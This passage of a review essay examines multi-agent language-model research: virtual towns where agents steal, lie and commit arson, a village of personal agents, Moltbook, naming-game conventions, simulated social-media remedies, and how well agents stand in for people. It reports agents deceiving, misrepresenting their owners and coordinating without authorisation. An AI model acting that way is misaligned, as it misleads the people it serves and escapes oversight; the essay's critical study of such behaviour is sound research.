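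Akkil and colleagues argue that the model mattered more than the role, because the risk researcher committed violations in 3.6% of its actions when it ran on Grok and 0.07% when it ran on Claude. But the Grok version lived in the Grok town and the Claude version in the mixed town, so the two versions also had different neighbors. The model also doesn't explain everything, since the three Gemini agents in the mixed town had violation rates of 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%. The lowest rate belonged to the conflict mediator, despite its aggressive instructions.

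### 237 or 352

Emergence AI reported 352 crimes in the mixed town in its post, but the breakdown by agent in the research paper adds up to 237. Akkil and colleagues don't explain the difference. The smaller figure can't be the result of a narrower definition of crime, because it includes Kade's threat, which wouldn't count as a crime under their main definition.

The two figures may come from different runs or different cut-off dates, but other numbers don't match either. The breakdown attributes 28 fires to Flora and 55 to the whole town, but elsewhere the same paper gives a total of 56 for Flora's campaign. A third figure, 600, comes from the language model that searched for lies and also flagged other violations. We can set it aside because it includes failed attempts and agents' later mentions of what they had done.

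Even if the other eight agents committed all 115 missing crimes, Flora and Mira would still account for 61% of the total. So they committed most of the crimes whichever figure is correct, but the exact rates in the comparison of models are less certain.

The mixed town also shows how a few agents can determine the figures for a whole population. Its crime total rose quickly and then levelled off, perhaps because the worst offenders left. This is a simpler explanation than internal restraint, which Akkil and colleagues suggest as a possibility. Huxiu reports that the residents voted four to one to expel Flora and Mira together, with Mira casting the decisive vote in favour. Removing those two from the five voters leaves the three agents that survived to the end. The language model's count of suspected violations also fits this explanation, rising by dozens a day until 12 April and then by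 only three over the next two days.

### What repeating the runs can and can't settle

Each town's published figures come from a single run. Akkil and colleagues acknowledge this and make no statistical claims about which model is better. They also say that they ran each town several times, and that the broad outcome was the same each time even though the numbers varied. This matters because one early quarrel could easily decide the outcome of a single run with ten agents. If the Claude town stayed peaceful and the Grok town collapsed every time, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But they don't say how many runs they did or give figures for the others, so outsiders can't judge how similar the outcomes were.

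Repeated runs can show that the Grok town reliably collapses, but a similar outcome in the mixed town wouldn't show that a Claude agent steals every time. If the same models always had the same roles, more runs also wouldn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the role. The researchers could separate them by swapping models between roles and repeating the mixed town with each arrangement.

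Akkil and colleagues also caution that, to keep costs down, they used cheaper models rather than each company's best. They describe the four models as matched by cost, but the match looks rough. The Grok version had no reasoning step, and Sonnet is not Anthropic's smallest model line. The differences between towns may therefore partly reflect differences in capability, especially in basic tasks such as remembering to recharge.

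The most serious limitation is that crime in these towns consists of using tools supplied by the designers, who included punching, stealing and arson to create moral dilemmas. The instructions describe violence as criminal, but they also list punching and intimidation as ways to restore influence, one of four needs an agent has to look after. According to the arson tool's description, arson is an extreme crime, and an agent should use the tool only if its character is driven to destruction, revenge or chaos. This could prompt a model to play such a character.

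All five towns had the same instructions, so their wording alone can't explain why the towns turned out differently. But the wording could have affected the amount of crime in every town, and some models may be more inclined than others to treat the town as a drama. An agent that burns down a library in a game-like town may not delete a company's files. To predict whether it would, researchers would need to simulate the company's systems, with the tools and permissions the agent would have at work.

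Emergence AI concludes that developers need formally verified safeguards, which block a forbidden action whatever the agent decides. Such a safeguard would prevent arson, since an agent can't use a tool that the software blocks. But the experiment didn't compare towns with and without these safeguards, and they would be harder to build against lying, because an agent can lie in an ordinary message.

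### A village with real residents

In June 2026, a temporary community in Healdsburg, California, offered people their own AI agents for a month. In its plan, Edge Esmeralda (2026) expected more than 500 participants in total, with about 150 there at any one time. This Agent Village had 239 agents, according to the organisers' report, Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*. Huxiu's article describes 239 residents with an agent each, but the organisers' figure is the number of agents, and participants could choose whether to claim one.

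These agents worked for particular people. They answered questions about the calendar, booked events and negotiated introductions with other agents. Participants sent them 4,866 messages, or about 20 per agent. The matching system found 9,688 possible connections and suggested 572 of them. In 147 cases, both people agreed and started chatting. For the introductions that people accepted, the agents' negotiation typically took about five seconds and the people typically took 20 hours to agree.

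The agents also did some political work. Participants built them a public forum in the style of Moltbook, a social network for AI accounts, where the agents wrote 469 posts and worked on a constitution. Residents used their agents to create 82 AI representatives, which evaluated proposals and helped divide $10,000 among projects including 3D-printer filament and a hat made from recycled fishing nets. Each representative estimated how much good additional money would do for each proposal, and a program combined the estimates into ten allocations of $1,000. One owner said their representative had voted much as they would have. But the owners didn't approve the final allocation, and Cosmos Institute doesn't report how often they would have disagreed with it.

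Some agents invented details about their owners or attributed to them ideas they had never had. Together, the agents used up a shared supply of credits, although each was only trying to help its owner. Some residents had more promising introductions than they could follow up. One heard from four or five people who wanted to meet after a single talk, and arranging the meetings became a chore.

This supports Akkil and colleagues' more modest claim that developers need to test groups of agents as well as individual ones. It provides no evidence on whether agents learn bad behaviour from each other. The village's agents had no arson tool, didn't have to compete for energy to survive, and had owners who could correct them. Cosmos Institute also doesn't compare agents running on different models.

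The organisers wrote down several predictions before the village opened. They expected people to hand over practical tasks sooner than relationships, which fits the report that early questions were mostly about things like dinner and the calendar. They also expected people with active agents to make more new acquaintances than those with idle agents. The 147 accepted introductions don't test this, because the report gives no figure for people with idle agents, who could have met as many people over dinner. The organisers also predicted that some agents would collude or misrepresent their owners' wishes. The report describes invented ideas and overused credits but no collusion, and it gives no details of how thoroughly anyone looked for it.

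A separate project with a similar name, the AI Village, gives each of its 15 agents a computer and has been running for about a year. Shaastra, a magazine from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, reports that the agents mostly cooperate but sometimes deceive. The project isn't a controlled experiment either, so it can show that agents behave this way outside a game but not what causes it.

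Large groups of agents have also coordinated without authorisation outside simulated societies, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which reports on a joint inquiry by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. Such coordination therefore isn't limited to virtual towns, but the inquiry doesn't show that the agents would have behaved better in a different group.

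## AI accounts in simulated and real social networks

Agents in the virtual towns interacted mostly with other agents, but automated accounts on a social network can also influence people. Shirado and Christakis (2020) tested this in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* with 1,024 people in 64 networks averaging 16 people each. The participants played a public-goods game, which gave them the same temptation to free ride as Koster and colleagues' shared fund did when everyone got equal shares.

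The researchers added bots to some of the networks, using simple programs that knew only what was happening near them. The most successful bots intervened in people's choice of partners, and cooperation rose from 60.4% at baseline to 79.4% by the end. This probably worked because the bots made it easier for people stuck with free riders to find better partners instead of ceasing to contribute. The result comes from real people rather than stand-ins, but a game with a fixed goal is much simpler than a social network.

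### Agreeing on a name

Groups also develop conventions, such as which greeting to use, without anyone being in charge. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) used the naming game, which researchers had already tried with human players, to test whether groups of language-model agents would develop conventions too.

In each interaction, the program picks two agents at random from a group of 24. Both choose a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, each agent gains 100 points, and if not, each loses 50. Each agent can see its last five interactions and is instructed to maximise its own points. The instructions don't mention a group, so the agent has no reason to try to make everyone agree.

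The groups agreed on a letter anyway. With three of the four models, everyone was using the same one within about 15 rounds, and groups of 200 took about as many rounds as small groups. Chance alone did not determine which letter a group settled on.

Suppose the list contains only Q and M, and all the agents run on Llama 3.1, one of the four models. Ana chooses Q and Ben chooses M, so both lose points. Each then meets someone new. After a mismatch this model nearly always switches, so Ana plays M (95% of the time) and Ben plays Q (over 99%). If both fail to match again, Ben goes back to M 85% of the time, but Ana goes back to Q only 45% of the time. Their histories are mirror images, so these rates would be equal if the model treated the two letters alike.

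Small asymmetries like this add up. Agents with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time in 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from 50%, yet all 40 groups settled on M. Testing the agents one at a time before they had any history would not have revealed this bias.

### Overturning a convention

Once a group has agreed, a few stubborn members may be able to change its mind. Baronchelli (2018), in *The emergence of consensus*, notes that real social consensus is often fragile, citing changing attitudes to unmarried couples and same-sex relationships. To test whether a few members can overturn a consensus, Flint Ashery and colleagues added committed agents, which always play the rival letter. The table shows how many they needed to convert the whole group.

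| Model | Group size | To overturn the letter the group favours | To overturn the other letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the less favoured letter on their own, even when all of them had been using it.

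In a similar experiment with people, Centola and colleagues (2018) found that about a quarter of the group had to be committed for the group to tip. Claude comes closest to this, with five committed agents, one short of exactly 25%. A researcher who tested only Claude might have concluded that language models tip at about the same point as people, but the thresholds for the other three models range from 0% to 67%. All four models are now old, and we can't predict a newer model's threshold from the table.

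The thresholds also depend on the design. For most of the models, the committed agents had 30 rounds to succeed, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time. Llama 3 agents remembered three interactions instead of five, and the researchers ran each test with these agents only three times. The threshold for people isn't constant either. It ranges from 10% to 40% in theoretical models, and some observers of real social change think that as little as 0.3% of a population can be enough.

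### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have been trained on descriptions of such games and merely reproduced the known result. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the game resembled. Most models identified a coordination game and the benefit of repeating a successful choice. The models were worse at predicting that everyone would end up with the same choice.

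In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that the models believed they were playing with a single partner. If agents always kept their first successful letter, different pairs would settle on different letters and the group would never agree. Knowledge of the game also doesn't determine which letter should win, and can't explain why Llama 3.1 agents abandon a letter that everyone is already using.

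This reply is convincing on the favoured letters and the tipping points. But the objection still matters if the results are used as evidence about people, because a model trained on accounts of human experiments could reproduce their outcome without deciding as people do. Flint Ashery and colleagues don't use their agents as stand-ins for people. A shared bias in a group of deployed AI agents is a problem whether or not it comes from their training data.

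Barrie and Törnberg add that people have a similar problem. They cite research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the outcome theory predicts for a coordination game.

### Six remedies for social media

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a simple platform with 500 users simulated by a language model. The users' age, income, politics and other traits came from an American election survey. At each step the program picks a user at random, and GPT-4o-mini decides whether that user posts about a news story, reposts something or follows someone. The user's feed shows five posts from accounts they follow and five popular posts from accounts they don't. A run lasts 10,000 steps, so each user gets about 20 turns.

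Three familiar problems appeared without any complicated recommendation algorithm. First, users mostly followed members of their own party. Larooij and Törnberg measured this with the E–I index,

E–I = (cross-party links − same-party links) / all links

which averaged −0.84. That means only about 8 links in 100 crossed party lines. Second, the most popular 10% of users had 75–80% of all followers, and 10% of posts got 90% of the reposts.

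Third, more partisan users tended to have more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in follower numbers. In one of the five runs, the correlation was practically zero.

Larooij and Törnberg then tried six remedies that other researchers had proposed.

| Remedy | Followers of the most popular user | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | |
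| Show posts from accounts not followed in time order | 56 | Attention much more equal, but partisan users gain influence |
| Show heavily reposted posts less | 132 | Attention somewhat more equal |
| Show more posts from the other party | 188 | Very little |
| Favour empathetic and well-reasoned posts | 168 | Cross-party links rise to about 13%, and partisan users lose influence, but overall attention is slightly less equal |
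| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | Slightly more following and reposting |
| Hide biographies | 192 | Very little |

No remedy solved all three problems, and the most effective one against inequality made the third problem worse. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may come from the basic structure of social media, where reposts bring followers and followers bring more reposts. The results for the time-ordered feed support this explanation for inequality, because the feed breaks that loop and spreads attention out, but not for partisan sorting, which hardly changed.

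They describe the effects as upper bounds on what would happen on a real platform, because they applied each remedy in an extreme form. But this is true only if people respond no more strongly than the agents do. The first four remedies also changed only half of the feed, the five posts from accounts that the user didn't follow.

Some of the results agree with studies of real platforms. Larooij and Törnberg cite evidence that showing people posts from the other side isn't enough to bring them together, which matches the result of their simulation. They also cite evidence that people use a platform less when its feed is chronological. Their simulation could not have shown this, because the program decides whose turn it is, and virtually every turn ended in a post or a repost. Simulated users can't lose interest and leave, which is a serious omission for a company deciding whether to adopt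 a chronological feed.

### More news in the feed

A simulated remedy is more credible if researchers can compare it with a human experiment. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for one way of getting people to engage with reliable news. The researchers used OASIS, a framework for simulating social media with language-model users, with 15,000 agents of different ages, genders and education levels. Over 20 steps, each agent saw feeds of 40 real Twitter posts and could like, comment, repost or follow.

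| Change to the feed | News as a share of the agent's actions |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 7.6% |
| Four news posts added | 12.0% |
| Two added, apparently posted by celebrities | 15.0% |
| Two added near the top of the feed | 40.8% |

The researchers compared this result with an earlier experiment on people by Yu and colleagues, which also increased the amount of news in feeds. They divided the increase in engagement with news by the increase in the amount of news shown. With two added posts, for example, the agents' engagement rose by 6.5 percentage points while the share of news in the feed rose by just under 5 points, a ratio of about 1.3. Li, Wertz and colleagues report that, by this measure, the effect on people was in the same direction and similar in size.

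This is better evidence than most simulated platforms have, but the two studies measured different things. Yu and colleagues recorded how much news people watched, whereas the simulation counted likes, comments, reposts and follows. The comparison also covers only the added posts, and nobody checked the much larger effect of moving news to the top. The direction of that effect is probably right, because people also pay more attention to the top of a feed. But each agent reads all 40 posts at once, and some shopping agents also favoured the first item in a list, so the 40.8% figure may partly reflect how language models read.

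The researchers excluded 1,165 agents that never did anything. If the five groups started out equal, about 550 of these agents were in the group with the unchanged feed, compared with 120 to 170 in each of the others. Excluding them probably makes the effects look smaller than they were, because it removes more inactive agents from the group with the least engagement than from any other group.

### Imitating real users

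A simulated platform can reproduce general patterns even if its users don't behave much like real ones. *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (Münker, Schwager and Rettinger, 2026) measured how well a small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, could imitate particular users of X. The model was asked to write posts in the style of named politicians, or to answer a post as an ordinary user would, given some of that user's earlier replies. The researchers tested it with prompts alone, then after fine-tuning (further training) on real posts and replies.

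| Replies by ordinary users | English, prompts only | English, fine-tuned | German, prompts only | German, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the real wording (0 to 1) | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Correlation with the real reply's sentiment | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Length compared with the real reply | 1.3 times | 0.9 times | 2.0 times | 0.8 times |

Low overlap in wording doesn't prove the simulation is poor, because there are many ways to say the same thing. The sentiment scores are more worrying, since a study of online hostility needs simulated users who are angry about the same things as real ones. Fine-tuning helped a lot in English but much less in German. The weaker German results may be partly due to measurement error, because the researchers scored sentiment with tools trained on English.

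A separate program predicted whether a user would reply to a post at all. It was right about 97% of the time in English and 70% in German. But the user had replied to half of the posts in this test, and real users ignore nearly everything they see. If a user replied to 1 post in 100, then out of 10,000 posts the English program would correctly predict about 97 of the 100 replies, but it would also predict about 277 replies that never happened. About three-quarters of the replies in a simulation built on it would be spurious.

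Münker and colleagues recommend that researchers test simulated users against real ones before running a simulation, and use them only in the setting where they were fitted and tested. Their results come from the most active users and from one small model, so a better model might do well with prompts alone, though researchers would still have to check.

This advice applies to the six remedies because Larooij and Törnberg's simulated users were guided by prompts and had not been fitted to real people's online behaviour. Münker and colleagues also cite Chang and colleagues (2025), who found that language models generate otherwise realistic social networks but overestimate how much people sort themselves by politics. If so, the 8% of links that crossed party lines is probably too low.

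### A network for AI agents

Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Agents post, comment, vote and create communities, while people are only supposed to watch. Within days, agents had apparently founded a religion about crustaceans, debated their own consciousness and announced that humanity was obsolete. Meta bought the site in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

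Moltbook has an advantage over a simulation for research on AI agents because nobody designed it to test a hypothesis. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) finds several regularities there that also appear in human communities. A few posts get far more engagement than the rest, and attention to a post falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is its age, so a post gets about a tenth as much attention after ten hours as it did after one.

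We can learn little from these similarities about how the agents interact. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) compared Moltbook's first six months with six months of Reddit in 2008, just after Reddit began letting users create communities.

| | Moltbook | Early Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that posted or commented | 183,565 | 121,999 |
| Share of these that ever commented | 25% | 41% |
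| Comments per commenting account | 390 | 62 |
| Similarity of communities that share users | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Same measure with communities shuffled at random | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Distance between a community's name and its content | 0.55 | 0.46 |

On Reddit, people who commented in one community tended to comment in others on related subjects. Agents on Moltbook did this only slightly more than would be expected by chance. Moltbook's communities also drifted away from the subjects in their names over time, while Reddit's stayed about as close to theirs as before.

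The clearest difference is that Reddit users more often answered each other, while Moltbook's agents wrote far more comments but mostly commented on others' posts without getting into an exchange. Most agents also left quickly, with tens of thousands active for less than two weeks and only hundreds for three months or more. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the site may be a thin imitation of human social life, or that agents may socialise very differently from people.

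Reddit in 2008 is an imperfect comparison because it was a growing site with a particular kind of user. Moltbook's early fame also attracted many owners who probably just wanted to try it once, so the rapid departures may reflect the owners' interest more than anything about the agents.

### Who was really posting?

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as a society of over two million registered agents with no human users. Both parts of this description are doubtful, because fewer than 184,000 accounts had posted or commented by the end of July, and many of those had people behind them.

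*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that, in Moltbook's first few days, the security company Wiz discovered an unprotected database showing that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents then registered. The news site 404 Media found in the same few days that people could post as any agent. In Li's own data, which cover the first two weeks, four accounts wrote 32% of all comments until the site intervened.

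Li tried to separate the agents acting on their own from those that people were prompting. The agents' software typically wakes them every four hours or more to look at the site and decide whether to post. An agent left alone should therefore post fairly regularly, while a person may prompt one at any time. For each account, Li calculated

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

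If an agent posts after gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours, the coefficient of variation (CoV) of those gaps is 0.16. Gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 12, 0.5 and 7.2 hours have the same average but a CoV of 1.2. Li counted accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this standard, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six viral phenomena, and none began with a clearly autonomous account. Four came from accounts with signs of human involvement, the site's design prompted one, and the origin of the last was unclear.

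The 15.3% figure for autonomous agents is probably too low. If an agent runs every four hours and posts with probability p each time, its CoV is √(1 − p). An agent that posts half the time therefore has a CoV of 0.71 and falls in the uncertain group, even though nobody is prompting it. It has to post more than three-quarters of the time to count as autonomous.

Unlike this kind of hesitation, an interruption can push the CoV above 1. An agent with 19 gaps of four hours and one of 44 hours has a CoV of about 1.45. Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours in its first week, so the 54.8% figure depends heavily on how the calculation treats that gap.

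Li uses the same shutdown to check the method. Every agent's owner had to log it in again afterwards, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits the idea that people were closely involved with those accounts. But timing had no clear relationship with the content of the posts or the characteristics of the owners' Twitter accounts. The method is therefore good enough to cast doubt on the viral stories, but not to estimate how many of Moltbook's agents were acting alone.

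An owner influences even a perfectly regular agent. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, though some leave it much more freedom than others. An agent that founds a religion may be following a suggestion in such a file.

### Which predictions hold up

Larooij and Törnberg's result on unequal attention is the best supported. In their simulation, 10% of posts got 90% of the reposts. On Moltbook, 10% of posts got 96.64% of the upvotes, according to research cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026). *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) finds less inequality between accounts, with the top 10% receiving nearly half of all interactions. But this result was easy to predict, because attention is also concentrated in human networks. Moltbook's early figures are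 also suspect because one person could control hundreds of agents.

The prediction that users sort themselves into like-minded groups has less support. The simulated users sorted strongly by party, while Moltbook's agents sorted only weakly by subject. This doesn't refute the simulation, because the two kinds of sorting are different and most Moltbook agents don't have a political affiliation assigned from an election survey. But it suggests that language-model agents don't always sort strongly when they share a network.

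The naming game is harder to compare with Moltbook, because agents on Moltbook get no points for agreeing and the studies described here didn't introduce committed minorities. The drift between communities' names and their content at least shows that agents don't reliably keep a shared understanding of what a community is for.

Moltbook could test one of the six remedies much more directly by showing a time-ordered feed to a randomly chosen group of its agents and measuring whether their votes spread more evenly across posts. The simulation predicts a large effect. A positive result would support the prediction for AI accounts, but testing it for people would require the same experiment on a network that people use.

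## Whether language-model agents can stand in for people

An experiment on Moltbook could show how AI accounts respond to a different feed, but people who design social networks, markets and taxes mostly want to know how humans will respond. Language-model agents can help with that only by standing in for people. The most detailed evidence on how well this works comes from individuals answering questions alone.

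### A thousand interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built agents to imitate 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours, using a script written by sociologists that covered childhood, education, family and views on current issues. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. To create each agent, the researchers put one person's whole transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

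The people and their agents then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes. The agents matched their human counterparts' answers 68.85% of the time. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. Park and colleagues divide the first figure by the second to describe the agents as 85% as accurate as the people themselves, but the agents still got nearly a third of the answers wrong.

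The ratio also doesn't show how much of the score anyone could get without knowing the person. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, a revised version of the same study, reports this baseline. It uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and 150 of the questions. The last column shows how much of the gap between the baseline and the person's own consistency each method closes.

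| Method | Answers that match the person's | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Always pick the commonest answer | 59.3% | 0% |
| Agent with demographic details only | 60.4% | 5% |
| Agent with the interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Agent with the person's other survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Agent with both | 72.8% | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Always picking the most common answer would score 75% on the ratio that produced the well-known 85%. The interviews clearly help, but demographic details add almost nothing, and many simulated populations consist of agents with little more than an age, a sex and a political party. A conventional statistical method, trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, scored 72.6%, about as well as the best agents. The agents' main advantage over this method is that they don't need anyone's answers to the question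 being asked.

Participants also played five economic games for real money, including the prisoner's dilemma. Giving agents interviews and survey answers didn't help them match people's choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, those agents were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for agents given demographic details. People's own choices differed by 0.21 on average when they played again two weeks later. The agents also stayed too close to the choice that earns the most money. This is a serious weakness for simulated markets and fisheries, which depend on what people do when something is at stake.

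In the first version of the study, people and agents also took part in five published psychology experiments. The same four of the five original findings held up in both groups, but the agents reacted far too strongly. In one experiment, the treatment moved people by 0.33 standard deviations and agents by 2.97. Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between the human and simulated effects, but this depends heavily on one experiment with an enormous effect in both groups. Among the other four, the correlation is about 0.75.

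### Accurate individuals, inaccurate crowds

Researchers can make a simulation more accurate about individuals while making it worse as a model of the group. Suppose 60 of the 100 people in a town support a new tax. A program that simulates every resident as a supporter is correct for 60% of them, but its town has no opposition. A program that makes each resident a supporter with a probability of 60%, without knowing who actually supports the tax, is correct for only 52% of residents on average (0.6² + 0.4²), but it gets the town's split about right.

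Park and colleagues measured several distortions of this kind. Agents given only demographic details varied too little, and their attitudes were too closely tied to each other and to their politics. Adding interviews and survey answers closed between 46% and 64% of the gap on seven of the eight measures. The exception was the measure of excessive rationality in the economic games.

Too little variety can completely change a collective result. In Granovetter's crowd, a slightly narrower spread of thresholds cut the riot from nearly everyone to about six people. Too little variety can also mislead an AI system that trains among the stand-ins. *Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which defends simulating people with language models, describes a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 points. Each player gets what she asks for, plus 20 more if she asked for exactly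 one point less than her opponent. People choose a wide range of numbers, with a median of 17, but language models in an experiment by Gao and colleagues almost always chose 19 or 20.

If the stand-ins were evenly split between 19 and 20, an AI system trained against them would learn to exploit that habit by asking for 19, which earns 29 points on average. Asking for 19 wins the bonus only when the opponent asks for 20, but at least half of people ask for 17 or less.

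Simulating more agents doesn't solve this. If their errors were independent, those of a thousand agents would mostly cancel out, but agents that run on one model tend to make the same mistakes. When the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, the average of n agents is only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, a thousand agents are worth about ten.

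Researchers often try to create variety by giving each agent a different age, ethnicity or occupation. Anthis and colleagues warn that this can produce differences between groups while making the agents within each group alike. A simulated population with diverse demographics may therefore still consist of a few stereotypes.

### An old problem with new agents

*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews how researchers check agent-based models that use language models. Other researchers could almost never replicate earlier agent-based models, which did not use language models, and some of the findings turned out to be caused by software bugs. Many social scientists also considered the agents in those models too simple to represent people.

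Language models address the second complaint, because their agents can remember, argue and make plans. But they also make simulations harder to check. Nobody can trace why a model gave a particular answer, and it may answer differently next time. It may also exaggerate stereotypes, or behave erratically in situations unlike those in its training data. Larooij and Törnberg found that many studies judge their simulations by whether the agents seem plausible, or by outcomes only loosely connected to the mechanism they claim to explain. They conclude that these simulations lack both the simplicity of a formal model, such as Schelling's checkerboard, and the evidence behind a model fitted to data. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) also treats validation as a major open question.

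### An audit of 576 simulations

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) quantifies these concerns by judging 576 simulations of social behaviour with language models against six criteria, whose initials spell PIMMUR. A search of four databases found the simulations in 350 papers from December 2022 to May 2026.

| Criterion | What it requires | Simulations that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or role | 85.4% |
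| Interaction | Agents respond to each other, not to figures the researcher supplies | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep information from one round to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't push agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Models can't tell which experiment they are in | 37.7% |
| Realism | The researchers compare the outcome with data on people | 36.1% |

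Of the 576 simulations, 91.1% failed at least one criterion, only 14 (2.4%) met all six, and the rest lacked the information needed for a full verdict. The 91.1% failure rate is less bad than it sounds, because it is hard to meet six criteria at once. If the criteria were independent, the rates in the table would imply that only about 4% of simulations met them all. The last three rows are more informative. Of the simulations whose realism the auditors could judge, nearly two-thirds offered no comparison with human data.

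To test unawareness, the auditors showed each simulation's instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked which social phenomenon the researcher was studying. A simulation failed if at least three of the six models identified the phenomenon. Overall, the models answered correctly 65.2% of the time. They were right about 91% of the time for public-goods games and shared resources, such as the fisheries described earlier. For open-ended agent societies they were right only 25% of the time, but none of those societies met the realism criterion.

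In a pilot review of 39 papers, older models such as GPT-4o had recognised 50.8% of the experiments. The auditors conclude that the problem gets worse as models become more capable. This is plausible, since newer models know more social science, but the two figures come from different sets of papers. Testing old and new models on the same 39 papers would show how much of the increase is due to the models.

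### Five experiments run again

The auditors also reran five published experiments, first in their original form and then in a form that met the criteria.

| Experiment | Main change | Original | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news among 30 agents | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | 56.1% believed it at the end | 32.8% |
| Friends and enemies among 3 agents | Agents had to infer relationships from conversation | 60.7% of groups balanced | 34.4% |
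| Message passed along a chain of 15 agents | Removed "as accurately as possible" | Slower loss of meaning | Faster, by 0.011 per retelling on a similarity score |
| Following the crowd on 2,152 questions | Peers argued for an answer instead of appearing in a list | Odds of switching 1.54 times as high | Odds of switching lower |
| Friendships in a network of 300 agents | Agents met and talked instead of seeing friend counts | Exponent of 1.90 | 2.13, no reliable difference |

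A group of three is balanced if all are friends, all are enemies, or two friends share an enemy. The exponent in the last row is the α in a distribution where the number of agents with k friends falls roughly as k^(−α), so most agents have few friends and a few have very many.

This network pattern persisted after the redesign. The difference between the two exponents could be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.84, a range that includes zero. The original researchers had to shuffle the agents' names to correct for the model's bias toward some of them. The pattern appeared in the new version without this correction, which makes the result somewhat more convincing.

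According to the audit's summary, the reported phenomena often vanish or reverse, but most of the measured changes are smaller than that. Belief in the fake news and the share of balanced groups each fell by a little over two-fifths. An odds ratio of 1.54 would mean, for example, that 30% of agents followed the crowd instead of 40%.

The fake-news experiment is the cleanest of the five because the auditors removed a single instruction and changed nothing else. Agents given the instruction repeated it in their reasoning and endorsed the story, while many of those without it said the claim needed independent verification. When the auditors reworded the rest of the prompt, the gap between the two versions shrank from 23 percentage points to 16.

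The test of friends and enemies is harder to interpret because several things changed at once, including the measurement. In the original, agents said whether their opinion of another agent was positive or negative. In the redesign, they wrote descriptions, which a separate program classified as positive or negative. Removing the instruction from the message chain is also debatable. People playing the telephone game are normally supposed to repeat the message accurately, so agents without that goal aren't obviously more realistic.

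The auditors chose the five experiments because each had public code, broke the rule on control or on awareness, and came with a claim that the agents resembled people. The reruns show that such flaws can produce a result. Because the five weren't chosen at random, the reruns don't show how many of the other simulations would change.

### How far to trust the audit

The auditors used the same six models to judge whether prompts steered agents towards the expected result, and the models flagged 50.6% of the prompts. They checked these verdicts against human judgements of 33 simulations. The average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.49, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each judge flagged half of the prompts, this would mean they agreed about three-quarters of the time.

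That is only moderate agreement, and the models' labels also differed from each other. Gemini 3.7 Flash labeled 73% of the prompts neutral, while GPT-5.6-Terra labeled only 28% neutral. The models sometimes labeled ordinary personality descriptions as steering, which makes steering look more common than it is. Incomplete prompts in the published papers probably make it look less common. We can conclude that steering is common, but not exactly how common.

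The recognition test has a different weakness, because the auditors asked the models outright to identify the experiment. A model that can name a game when asked may not recognize it while playing, and even if it does, its choices may stay the same. The best evidence that recognition affects choices comes from the test of friends and enemies, where some agents cited the theory of social balance in their reasoning before choosing. Changes meant to hide the theory lowered the share of balanced groups by 26 percentage points, whereas adding conversation alone made almost no difference. But those changes also withheld information about who liked whom, so recognition may not explain the whole drop.

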